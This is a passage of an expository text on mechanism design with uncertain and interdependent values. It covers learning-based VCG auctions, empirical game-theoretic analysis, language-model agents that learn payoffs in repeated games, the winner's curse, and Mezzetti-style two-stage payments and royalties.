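Kandasamy and colleagues' algorithm, VCG-Learn, matches this rate, apart from logarithmic factors and a stronger dependence on the number of agents. It works in blocks, each starting with K rounds in which every agent tries every allocation free of charge. In the rest of the block, the algorithm selects the outcome that looks best on an optimistic reading of the reports, and calculates prices from estimated values. Block q has about (5/6) × K × √q of these later rounds. If K is 10, there are 8 in the first block and 83 in the hundredth,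 so free trials take up a shrinking share of the rounds. The seller can set prices at the high or low end of what the estimates allow, which determines whether she or the agents bear more of the uncertainty.

Agents can sometimes gain by lying under VCG-Learn, although they never can under ordinary VCG. Suppose Ann's free trial happens on a bad day, when the server is worth only 0.4 to her. If she reports 0.4, Ben may get the server for the rest of the block. If she suspects that the day was unusual and reports 0.9, she will probably win it at a price of about 0.6, which is a bargain for her. As trials accumulate, each report has less influence and the estimates improve, so she has less to gain from lying. Ignoring logarithmic factors, her total gain from lying grows no faster than T^(2/3), so her average gain per round falls towards zero. If the algorithm learns only from the free trials,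 this bound holds whatever the other agents do. A version that learns from every round wastes less, but its guarantee holds only if the other agents are honest or misreport consistently.

Kandasamy and colleagues think it reasonable to expect honesty when lying gains so little, especially from agents who don't know their own values. That seems right for a small customer, but a large one might collect a tiny gain a million times. The promise that honest agents won't lose by taking part is also only a long-run promise, so someone who leaves early may have paid too much. Agents who already know their values can avoid some of these problems by submitting them at the start. (Reports made after the fact have a further use when one agent's value depends on what another knows.)

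The losses from learning can also be very uneven. In a simulation, ten agents with average values between 0.2 and 0.9 competed for a single item over 3,000 rounds. The agent who valued it most and the seller both had fairly large regrets. The other nine agents eventually did better than they would have with known values, because they sometimes got the item free when they would otherwise never have received it.

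Some bidders can find out what an item is worth to them before they buy it, for example by paying for a survey of an oil field. The rules of the auction affect how much they choose to learn. Suppose an item is worth 6 to Ben, and is equally likely to be worth 10 or 0 to Ann. If Ann doesn't inspect it, her average value is 5, and under VCG the item goes to Ben. If she does, there is a 50% chance that she finds it is worth 10 to her, wins it and pays 6. Inspection is worth 0.5 × 4 = 2 to her. It also raises the average total value by 2, from 6 to 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8. She will therefore inspect the item exactly when the gain in average total value exceeds the cost of inspection. If the seller instead offered it to Ann for 9 before turning to Ben, inspection would be worth only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 to her. She would skip an inspection costing 1, even though it would raise the average total value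 by 2.

*Optimal Auction Design under Costly Learning* (Ozbek, 2025) uses this property of VCG to design a two-stage auction. Bidders first register a plan for learning their values and pay a fee, then bid under VCG. In the standard theory, a seller who wants the most revenue often sets a minimum price, which can leave the item unsold. Ozbek's seller charges the registration fee instead, and the design that earns the most revenue also produces the most total value. In the basic version, the seller must be able to confirm that bidders carried out their registered plans, but Ozbek later relaxes this assumption. The design suits oil fields better than fast servers, because bidders must be able to learn the item's value without having it.

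### Estimating a game from outside

An analyst may know the rules of a game well enough to simulate it but have no formula for the payoffs. Trading programs, for instance, may react to each other thousands of times in a day. Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024), in *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, survey a method for such cases that dates from around 2000:

1. Choose a small set of strategies for the players.
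2. Simulate combinations of these strategies many times, and average each player's payoffs.
3. Treat the averages as a payoff matrix and find its equilibria.
4. Look for new strategies that might do better, add them to the set and repeat.

An early study of pricing and bidding had up to twenty agents, each choosing among three strategies, which allows about 3.5 billion combinations. But if the agents are interchangeable, only the number using each strategy matters, which leaves 231 cases to simulate. *Self-Confirming Price Prediction Strategies for Simultaneous One-Shot Auctions* (2012) reports simulations of thousands of combinations of bidding strategies, each run at least a million times.

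*Exploiting Extensive-Form Structure in Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (2023) proves that the average of the simulated payoffs is an unbiased estimate of the true payoff. The optimizer's curse still applies to the strategy with the highest average. More simulations reduce this problem, since averaging a million runs cuts the typical error to a thousandth of that of a single run. They don't help if the simulator is inaccurate or if the analyst has left out an important strategy, in which case an apparent equilibrium may not be one because a player could gain by switching to the omitted strategy.

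The simulator also needs a rule for scoring outcomes. In the auction study, the researchers drew the bidders' values from distributions they had chosen. Analysts can therefore use simulation to study how strategies interact, but not to find out how much real players value the results.

An outsider has to observe the players to learn their utility functions. Many earlier methods assume that the players are already in equilibrium and use a fixed record of their behaviour, which may fit many different utility functions. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the outsider can intervene. In each round, she promises each player a payment for each action, sends private signals and watches what everyone does. The payments add directly to the players' utilities, so the utilities she recovers are in the same units as the payments.

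Suppose hiking is worth 0.8 to a player and swimming is worth 0.3, and an outsider wants to learn the difference. The outsider could raise the payment for swimming until the player switches, which should happen at 0.5. But a player who is still learning may switch too late, because her choices also reflect earlier payments. Zhang and colleagues instead set up a contest in which the player tries to maximize her utility plus payment, and the outsider adjusts the payments to minimize that total. In a simplified version, the outsider has to divide 0.5 in promised payments between the two activities. If the outsider promises 0.1 for hiking and 0.4 for swimming, the player can get 0.9 by hiking. Promising nothing for hiking and 0.5 for swimming limits her to 0.8, the lowest total possible. Over many rounds, the outsider's average payments approach this division, so the difference between them approaches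 the difference in utility. With several players, the outsider uses the signals to separate the problem into one for each player.

The method requires players to learn reasonably well, but not to know their own utilities. In the long run, each player's average payoff must be at least as high as what she could have got by repeating any single action, given what the others did. If red berries are the delicious ones, Ben fails this test, because he could have had a pie every week by always bringing red. The requirement also excludes players who deliberately act against their interests for a long time to mislead the outsider, perhaps in the hope of larger payments. The number of rounds needed is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the largest error the outsider will accept, so halving the error takes four times as many rounds. It also grows with the number of combinations of actions, which is over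 a million for twenty players with two actions each.

Even with perfect learning, an outsider can't fully recover a player's utilities from her behaviour. Her behaviour depends only on the differences in utility between her own actions, so it stays the same if her utility changes by an amount that depends only on what others do. In the game where Ann and Ben each either took $1 or had the experimenter give the other $3, taking was always worth $1 more to Ann than giving. She would behave identically if taking were worth $1, giving were worth nothing and Ben's choice didn't affect her. An outsider therefore can't distinguish a prisoner's dilemma from a situation in which neither player can help the other. The outsider can use the recovered utilities to predict behaviour, but not to judge which outcome would be best for the players.

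*Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games* (Yorulmaz and Başar, 2026) extends the approach to games with several stages. The outsider in this version sees only how each round turned out and what each player knew along the way. The method also needs far fewer rounds in simple games. For two players with two actions each, the formula for the number of rounds falls from 32,768/ε² to 32/ε², leaving out constant factors. The method requires players to keep what they learn under different signals separate, which a program can do more easily than a person.

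Both teams then use the recovered utilities to steer players towards an equilibrium that the outsider prefers. In Yorulmaz and Başar's version, the average payment per round falls towards zero, but it is only guaranteed to fall in proportion to T^(−1/8), where T is the number of rounds. At that rate, halving the average payment takes 256 times as many rounds. The outsider's preferred equilibrium may also be bad for the players, and she couldn't tell this from the recovered utilities.

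### Language models that learn their own payoffs

Language models increasingly act for people in markets, where they may have to learn the payoffs of their choices. *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (Kang, 2026) studies agents that see everyone's actions but only their own payoffs, which include random noise. Each agent has a list of payoff matrices that might be its own and a list of strategies that its opponent might be using. It updates the probability of each item by Bayes' rule, draws one item from each list according to those probabilities, and plays the best response as if both were true.

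Suppose an agent thinks the average payoff from mutual cooperation is equally likely to be 3 or 1, and individual payoffs vary around that average with normally distributed noise that has a standard deviation of 1. If it receives 2.6, the probability that the average is 3 rises to about 77%. If it then receives 3.2, the probability rises to about 97%.

Drawing a possibility at random also makes the agent explore. If Ben followed this procedure and gave a 10% chance to red being delicious, he would bring red about one week in ten and have an 88% chance of discovering the truth within twenty weeks. If he were certain about blue, he would never try red. Kang excludes that case by assuming that the true payoff matrix is on the agent's list with a positive probability. Kang also assumes that the agent's observations eventually rule out every matrix that would lead to different decisions. Under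 these assumptions, and similar ones about opponents' strategies, Kang proves that play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the remaining game. The proof doesn't cover some games, such as rock, paper, scissors.

Kang tested the procedure with Qwen 3.5-27B, a small open model, in five games that included a prisoner's dilemma and a contest between two shops over promotions. In one method, the model simply chose an action. In another, it predicted the opponent's next action and responded to it. In the third, it used the full procedure, inferring the opponent's strategy and comparing long-term plans. Kang ran each method 20 times on each game, and in each run two copies of the model played at least 200 rounds against each other.

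Looking only one step ahead can be enough to find an equilibrium of a single round, but not to sustain cooperation. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, and betraying a cooperator gives the betrayer 5. An agent that considers only the next round will betray. If the other player then retaliates for three rounds, in which neither gets anything, the betrayer ends up with 5. Cooperating over the same four rounds would have been worth about 8.2, even if each further round had only a 75% chance of happening. Kang predicted that the full procedure would sustain cooperation where one-step reasoning failed, and that this difference would remain when the agents had to infer their payoffs from noisy private observations. Kang reports that simulations confirmed the theory's predictions.

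The agents had considerable help in the experiment. Their prompts included labels for possible strategies, so they could choose from a list instead of inventing a way to cooperate. Each agent also played against a copy of itself, which probably made its opponent easier to predict. Agents from different developers, facing payoffs that nobody had listed, would have a much harder problem. In the theory, an agent can also remain ignorant of the payoffs for combinations of actions that never occur, as long as knowing them wouldn't change what it does.

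## When an outcome's value depends on what other agents know

Players who don't know what an outcome is worth to them can sometimes learn by trying it, but sometimes another player has the information they need. Someone buying a used van, for example, could value it more accurately if he knew what the owner knows about the engine. He can ask, but the owner may have a reason to mislead him. He can also learn something from the price the owner will accept.

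### Private, common and interdependent values

An agent has a private value for an item if nothing that other agents know would change what the item is worth to her. The customers who shared the fast server had private values, although they had to use the server to learn them. An item has a common value if it is worth the same to everyone but people have different information about its worth. An oil field comes close to having a common value, because the oil sells for the same price whoever pumps it, and each company has its own survey.

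Values are interdependent if an outcome's value to one agent depends on information that other agents hold. Feng and Wu (2026), in *Ex Post Strategy-Proofness*, use a simple formula for two bidders:

Ann's value = a + β × b

Ben's value = b + β × a

Here a is a number that summarizes what Ann knows, and b is a number that summarizes what Ben knows. If β is 0, both have private values, and if β is 1, the item has a common value. If β is between 0 and 1, each bidder's own information matters more to them than the other's does, but they would still like to know the other's.

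In many business decisions, an outcome's value depends on what other agents know. *Efficient Design with Interdependent Valuations* (Jehiel and Moldovanu, 1999) gives an example in which firms compete for licences to use an invention. A licence's value to one firm depends on its rivals' costs, which only the rivals know.

### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field, and each bids close to its own estimate of what the field is worth. Even if the estimates are right on average, the highest one is probably too high, and the company that made it wins the auction. This problem is called the winner's curse. It resembles the optimizer's curse, except that the other estimates belong to rivals. A sensible bidder therefore asks what the field would be worth if all its rivals had lower estimates, and bids less.

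Bazerman and Samuelson, in *I Won the Auction But Don't Want the Prize*, tested whether people do this. They held 48 auctions in MBA classes at Boston University for jars of coins and similar items, each worth $8. According to Thaler (1988), the students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the average winner lost about $2. Bazerman and Samuelson found that more bidders and greater uncertainty about the value made the problem worse.

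The same two researchers later devised a version with one buyer and one seller. A firm is worth v to its owner, who knows v. The buyer knows only that v is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and that the firm would be worth 1.5v under her management. She makes one offer, b, and the owner accepts if b is at least v.

Suppose she offers 60. If the owner accepts, v is between 0 and 60, so it averages 30. The firm is then worth 45 to her on average, and she has paid 60. In general, if she offers b and the owner accepts, she gets a firm worth 0.75b on average, so her average loss is a quarter of what she pays. Her best offer is 0, although the firm is always worth more to her than to the owner.

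In most experiments, people offer between 50 and 75. Ball, Bazerman and Carroll (1991), in *An evaluation of learning in the bilateral winner's curse*, asked people to write down their reasoning. They typically reasoned that the firm is worth 50 on average to its owner and therefore 75 to the buyer, so an offer of about 65 is good for both sides. This ignores what the owner's acceptance reveals about the firm's value.

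The economists Erik Eyster and Matthew Rabin suggested in 2005 that people correctly predict how often others will act in a certain way but underestimate how much those actions depend on private information. A buyer who ignores this dependence entirely would think that an offer of b has a b% chance of being accepted, and that the firm is worth 75 on average if she gets it. She would then offer 37.5, which maximises b × (75 − b).

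Charness and Levin (2009), in *The Origin of the Winner's Curse*, removed the seller to test whether the problem lies in how people think about others. Participants saw 100 face-down cards on a screen, with values from 0 to 99, then named a bid and picked a card. If the bid was at least as high as the card's value, they paid the bid and received 1.5 times the value. The best bid was still 0. Some participants first played 30 rounds of a simpler game in which every card was worth either 0 or 99.

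| Instructions | Order | Average bid | Bids of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 100 values first | 38.9 | 8% |
| Brief | simpler game first | 35.9 | 21% |
| Detailed, with more examples | 100 values first | 35.2 | 26% |
| Detailed, with more examples | simpler game first | 29.1 | 40% |

So people overbid even when there was no seller to misjudge. Many also overbid in the simpler game, where the only sensible bids were 0 and 99, and a bid of 99 had an even chance of winning 49.5 or losing 99. But when Charness and Levin presented the same choice to another group as a set of plain lotteries, about 80% chose correctly. Most people can apparently see that the gamble is bad once someone sets it out for them. They have more difficulty working out what they could infer from a future event, such as their bid succeeding.

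The evidence from real markets is weaker. Three petroleum engineers argued in 1971 that the winner's curse explained the oil industry's low profits on offshore leases. Later research, which Charness and Levin review, found that the companies made money on average, but most could have made more by cutting all their bids by a constant factor. Some may have bid too high because they misjudged the number of rivals, rather than because of the curse. Experience helps, but perhaps only with familiar tasks. Glenn Harrison and John List found that experienced bidders mostly avoided the curse in their usual role but often suffered from it in an unfamiliar one.

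### Why ordinary payments fail

Even bidders who reason perfectly may not reveal what they know. Suppose an auctioneer wants to give an item to whoever values it most. Under Feng and Wu's formula with β at 0.5, the item's value to each bidder is the bidder's own information plus half of the other's. If Ann's information is 8 and Ben's is 6, the item is worth 8 + 3 = 11 to her and 6 + 4 = 10 to him.

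Under the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves rule, Ann would pay the loss that she causes Ben. If both report honestly, she pays 10 and gains 1. But if she reports 6.2 instead of 8, the item appears to be worth 9.2 to her and 9.1 to Ben, so she still wins, pays only 9.1 and gains 1.9. She has a reason to make the item look worse than it is because her report affects the estimate of Ben's loss, which it would not do with private values.

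The auctioneer can prevent this by basing the price on the lowest report with which Ann could have won. She wins with any report above 6, so her price is what the item would be worth to Ben if her information were 6, which is 9. She pays 9 for any winning report. If her information were 5, the item would be worth 8 to her, so she would rather lose than pay 9.

This makes honesty an ex post equilibrium. Even if Ann knew everyone else's information, she couldn't gain by misreporting her own, as long as the others report honestly. If Ben instead reports 6 when his information is really 0, an honest Ann pays 9 for an item worth 8. *Interdependent Values without Single-Crossing* (2018) gives this as the reason not to expect honesty to be the best strategy against every possible report when values are interdependent.

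Feng and Wu work out when this stronger kind of honesty is still possible. Suppose each bidder's information is a number from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. If β is at most 0.1, payments can support any rule under which a bidder with higher information is at least as likely to win. If β is above 0.1, they can support only rules under which a bidder's own information doesn't affect her chance of winning. One step in Ann's own information changes her value by 0.1, but Ben's true information can change it by up to β. If β is larger than the step, Ann may value the item more with the lower information than with the higher, depending on what Ben really knows, so no price can separate the two cases. With fine enough steps, even a very small β is larger than the step. A 2025 companion paper shows that many more rules are possible if honesty has to be best only on average over what the others might know.

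The auctioneer's method also works only if Ann's information affects the item's value to her more than its value to Ben. If it affected Ben's value twice as much, better news about the item would be a reason to give it to him, but would also make Ann want it more. Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that suitable payments exist if each agent's information can be summed up in one number and the outcomes whose value to that agent rises most with the number are also those whose value to the group rises most.

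### When one number isn't enough

People often know more than one thing that affects an outcome's value. Suppose Ann owns a van and knows both its condition and how well it suits her work. The van is worth the sum of the two to Ann, and its condition plus 3 to Ben.

| | Worth to Ann | Worth to Ben | Who should have it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suits her work 4, condition 2 | 6 | 5 | Ann |
| Suits her work 1, condition 5 | 6 | 8 | Ben |

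The van is worth 6 to Ann in both cases, so she would make the same choice between the van and any sum of money. If one report lets her keep the van and another makes her sell it, she will choose whichever report leaves her better off, regardless of the van's condition. She is willing to be honest in both cases only if selling brings her exactly 6. But she isn't indifferent at that price when the van is worth 7 to her, so this solution fails for almost every other value. Jehiel and Moldovanu credit the economist Eric Maskin with an example of this kind.

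The main theorem covers a less obvious case. Suppose Ann and Ben are choosing a holiday together, and Ann knows something about both the lake and the mountains. Her knowledge of the lake matters equally to both of them, but her knowledge of the mountains matters only to her.

| | Lake, for Ann | Mountains, for Ann | Lake, for both | Mountains, for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann has very good news | 5 | 4 | 10 | 4 |
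| Ann has fairly good news | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 |

Ann prefers the lake by 1 in both rows, so payments can't give her a reason to distinguish between them. But counting only her news, the lake is better for the pair by 6 in the first row and by only 3 in the second. If Ben has his own reasons to prefer the mountains by 4, the pair should go to the lake in the first row and the mountains in the second.

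Jehiel and Moldovanu prove that when agents' information is independent and has several parts like this, a mechanism can be both honest and efficient only if

effect on Ann of news about the lake / effect on Ann of news about the mountains

is equal to the same ratio for the whole group. In the example, the first ratio is 1 and the second is 2. The ratios match if values are private, or if each piece of news affects everyone equally. Otherwise they match only by coincidence. The theorem doesn't depend on balancing the budget, so an outside subsidy wouldn't help. Jehiel, Meyer-ter-Vehn and colleagues (2006), in *The Limits of ex post Implementation*, reached a starker conclusion about ex post equilibrium. Except in special cases, the only rules without random choice that make honesty an ex post equilibrium are those that choose the same outcome whatever anyone reports.

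Both results have limits. Bikhchandani (2006) showed in *Ex post implementation in environments with private goods* that useful ex post mechanisms exist when people care only about what they receive, although this doesn't make them fully efficient. The assumption of independence also matters, because a mechanism can compare people's reports if several of them have evidence about the same facts. In *An Assignment Problem with Interdependent Valuations and Externalities* (2023), agents first report such evidence and the mechanism announces what the reports jointly imply. Everyone then has the same estimate of the shared facts, so values are effectively private and the ordinary rule works. The mechanism must reward honesty in this first stage, but McLean and Postlewaite (2015) showed in *Implementation with interdependent valuations* that small changes to the ordinary payments are enough when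 no single person's information matters much. That condition is more plausible for a thousand investors with similar reports than for the only person who has driven the van.

### Paying after the outcome

In 2004 the economist Claudio Mezzetti found another way around the impossibility, which depends on when the payments are made. Jehiel and Moldovanu's theorem concerns mechanisms that fix the outcome and the payments together. Nath, Zoeter and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, describe how Mezzetti separates them:

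1. The agents report their information.
2. The mechanism chooses the outcome with the highest total value according to those reports.
3. The agents experience the outcome and learn what it is worth to them.
4. They report these realised payoffs.
5. The mechanism settles the payments.

Each agent receives

the sum of the others' reported payoffs − an amount she can't expect to change by lying

Honesty is an equilibrium. Ann can't gain by lying in her second report, because her payment depends on the payoffs the others report, not on the one she reports. If everyone else is honest at both stages, she can't gain by lying in her first report either. She gets her own payoff from the outcome plus money equal to everyone else's payoffs, so apart from the amount she can't change, her utility is the true total value of the outcome the mechanism chooses. If she reports honestly, the mechanism chooses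 the outcome for which that total is highest.

The van shows what the delay achieves. A durable good suits the method, because Ben can drive the van for a few months before anyone pays. Leaving out the fixed amounts, Ann can expect:

| | If she keeps the van | If Ben gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Suits her work 4, condition 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Suits her work 1, condition 5 | 6 | 8 |

The van is still worth 6 to Ann in both cases, but if she gives it up, she is now paid what it turns out to be worth to Ben. She therefore wants to keep it in the first case and let him have it in the second, which is the efficient outcome in each. Exaggerating the van's condition wouldn't raise her payment, because the payment depends on Ben's experience of the van and not on her description. The ordinary rule, by contrast, estimated Ben's loss from Ann's own report.

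The fixed amounts keep the mechanism from having to pay out the van's whole value again. For example, if Ben gets the van and it is worth 8 to him, the mechanism might charge him 6, the value Ann reported for herself. After paying Ann 8, the mechanism would still be 2 short. Mezzetti's full version adjusts the fixed amounts so that the payments always add up to zero when everyone is honest.

Nath and colleagues extend the idea to agents who deal with each other repeatedly. In their example, hospitals send medical scans to outside experts. Each hospital knows how difficult its scans are, and each expert knows how skilled its staff are, but difficulty and skill can change over time. In each round, the mechanism assigns the work and settles the payments after the results are in. Their proof requires, among other things, that each participant's value depends only on the people chosen for the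 job, and that each one's skill or difficulty changes independently of the others'.

### Will people report what they experienced?

Mezzetti's proof shows that Ben can't gain by lying about the van after driving it, but he can't lose by it either. If he resents Ann, he can cost her 8 by saying the van was worthless. If she offers him $1 to say it was worth 20, he has no financial reason to refuse. The first stage works only if Ann expects honest reports in the second. In *A strict ex-post incentive compatible mechanism for interdependent valuations*, Nath and Zoeter (2013) point out that Mezzetti simply assumes the reports will be honest.

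The repaired mechanism fines each agent for inconsistent reports. It calculates what Ben's payoff should be from everyone's first reports, then fines him the square of the difference between that figure and the payoff he reports. If the first reports imply 8 and he reports 5, he pays 9. If everyone was honest in the first stage, he now does strictly better by telling the truth.

Nath and colleagues explain that the repair has a drawback: the first reports must stay secret. Suppose they are public. Ann's van suits her work and is in poor condition, so it is worth 6 to her and 5 to Ben. She claims instead that it hardly suits her (1) and is in superb condition (9). These reports imply that it is worth 12 to Ben, so the mechanism gives it to him. He discovers that it is worth 5, but saying so would bring a fine of 49, so he says 12. Ann receives 12 for a van that she should have kept. In Mezzetti's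 original mechanism, Ben could have told the truth without penalty. In the repaired version, secrecy keeps him from knowing which false value to report.

The fine also works as intended only if honest reports predict payoffs exactly. But a van in good condition can still break down. If Ben then gets 5 from it instead of the expected 8, he is fined 9 for reporting his experience accurately. Fining only large differences would be fairer to him but would leave him free to tell small lies.

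Other outcomes never produce a payoff that the owner can observe. *Efficient Bilateral Trade with Interdependent Values* (Kunimoto and Zhang, 2020) gives the example of a work of art whose value to its owner depends on how much other people appreciate it. She can't learn that by owning the picture. The full payoff of a career or a medical treatment may take decades to appear. Even a sincere report relies on memory, and people remember the worst moment and the end of an episode better than its length. If the van broke down the day before Ben's report was due, he would probably undervalue the months when it ran well, and Ann would bear the loss.

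### Will they take part?

A mechanism that gets people to report their information honestly is of little use if they would rather not take part. Kunimoto and Zhang study an owner and a possible buyer who each have information equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1. Each values the object at their own information plus some fraction of the other's. Without a subsidy, no mechanism that settles everything in one stage can make every efficient sale happen while keeping both traders honest and willing to take part.

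Mezzetti's mechanism also fails, because some traders would refuse to take part. When both fractions are one half, each trader's expected payoff in the version that balances the budget is the total value they expect given their own information, minus half the overall average total of 0.83. An owner whose information is 1 expects 1.25 from keeping the object but only 1.25 − 0.42 = 0.83 from joining. A fixed fee from the buyer could compensate her, but a buyer whose information is 0 expects to gain only 0.08, so he would refuse to pay the 0.42 she needs. Kunimoto and Zhang prove that the same problem arises for any two fractions between 0 and 1.

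They propose a different two-stage mechanism, in which nobody pays anything unless there is a sale. When there is one, the buyer usually pays the full value that the reports imply. He would like to understate his information to get a lower price, but this could prevent the sale. The owner would then keep the object, find that it was worth more than the reports implied, and say so, and the buyer would have to pay a large fine. (A buyer with such high information that a sale is certain never faces this check, so his price can't depend on his report.)

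This mechanism is efficient and attracts both traders whenever the buyer's fraction is no larger than the owner's, and in some other cases, such as when the owner's fraction is 1/3 and the buyer's is 1/2. It doesn't work when the owner's is 1/2 and the buyer's is 4/5. The traders still have no financial reason to be honest about their own experience, so the mechanism doesn't solve the problem that Nath and Zoeter raised.

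A seller can also use second reports against the buyers who make them. Mezzetti's companion paper on revenue, *Mechanism Design with Interdependent Valuations*, gives conditions under which a seller who knows nothing about an item's value can use buyers' reports of their payoffs to take all or almost all of the gains from the sale. Buyers who expected this would have little reason to spend money learning what the item was worth.

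All these results assume that utility is linear in money, so that an extra dollar is worth the same to a person however much she has and whatever the outcome. Without this assumption, adding Ben's payoff to Ann's in dollars doesn't make her want what is best for both. Suppose the van is worth 6 to Ann, while its value to Ben is equally likely to be 1 or 15, depending on whether he wins a delivery contract. His average is 8, so he should have it. If Ann has no other wealth and her utility is the square root of what she ends up with, keeping the van gives her √6 ≈ 2.45. Letting Ben have it gives her an average of (√1 + √15)/2 ≈ 2.44, so she would rather lie and keep it. The assumption is reasonable for a large company buying one van, but not for someone selling her only valuable possession, or for an outcome like parenthood that may change what money is worth to her.

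### Royalties and other contingent payments

Businesses often delay part of a payment without asking anyone to report a payoff. An oil company may pay the landowner a royalty, a share of the revenue from the oil. The buyer of a firm may owe more if the firm meets its targets. Kunimoto and Zhang compare two-stage mechanisms to academic jobs in which a university hires someone for a trial period, then improves the contract once both sides know how well the work has gone.

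A royalty can solve the company-purchase problem completely. Suppose the buyer offers the owner 80% of whatever the firm turns out to be worth under her management. The owner gets 0.8 × 1.5v = 1.2v, which is more than v, so he accepts whatever v is and doesn't have to reveal it. The buyer keeps 0.3v. Any share between two-thirds and 100% makes both of them better off at every value above zero, whereas any fixed price would lose the buyer money on average.

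However, an owner's choice between a royalty and cash can reveal something about v. An owner offered either 50 in cash or the 80% share will take the share if 1.2v is more than 50, so his choice shows whether v is above about 42. The buyer should not offer the cash, because only the owners of poor firms would take it.

In an auction, a royalty reduces the winner's curse. If the royalty is 25% and the winner has overestimated the revenue from an oil field by $10 million, she pays $2.5 million less in royalties than she expected. She still bears the other $7.5 million of the shortfall, so bidders should still be cautious.

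But royalties weaken a buyer's incentive to increase the value of what she has bought. A buyer who keeps only 20% of the firm's value will spend $1 on an improvement only if it adds more than $5. She may also hide revenue or move it to another business. Mezzetti's payments don't have the first problem, since Ben's payment doesn't depend on his own payoff and he keeps everything that an improvement adds. But someone would also have to pay Ann the amount that the improvement adds, and nothing stops Ben from misreporting that amount.

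A royalty therefore seems best when an auditor can check the result and the buyer's later effort matters little. When effort matters more, a smaller royalty combined with a fixed price is a compromise, although it leaves the buyer with more of the original uncertainty. Neither arrangement helps much when someone buys a painting only to look at it, because her enjoyment produces no revenue to share and nobody else can measure it.
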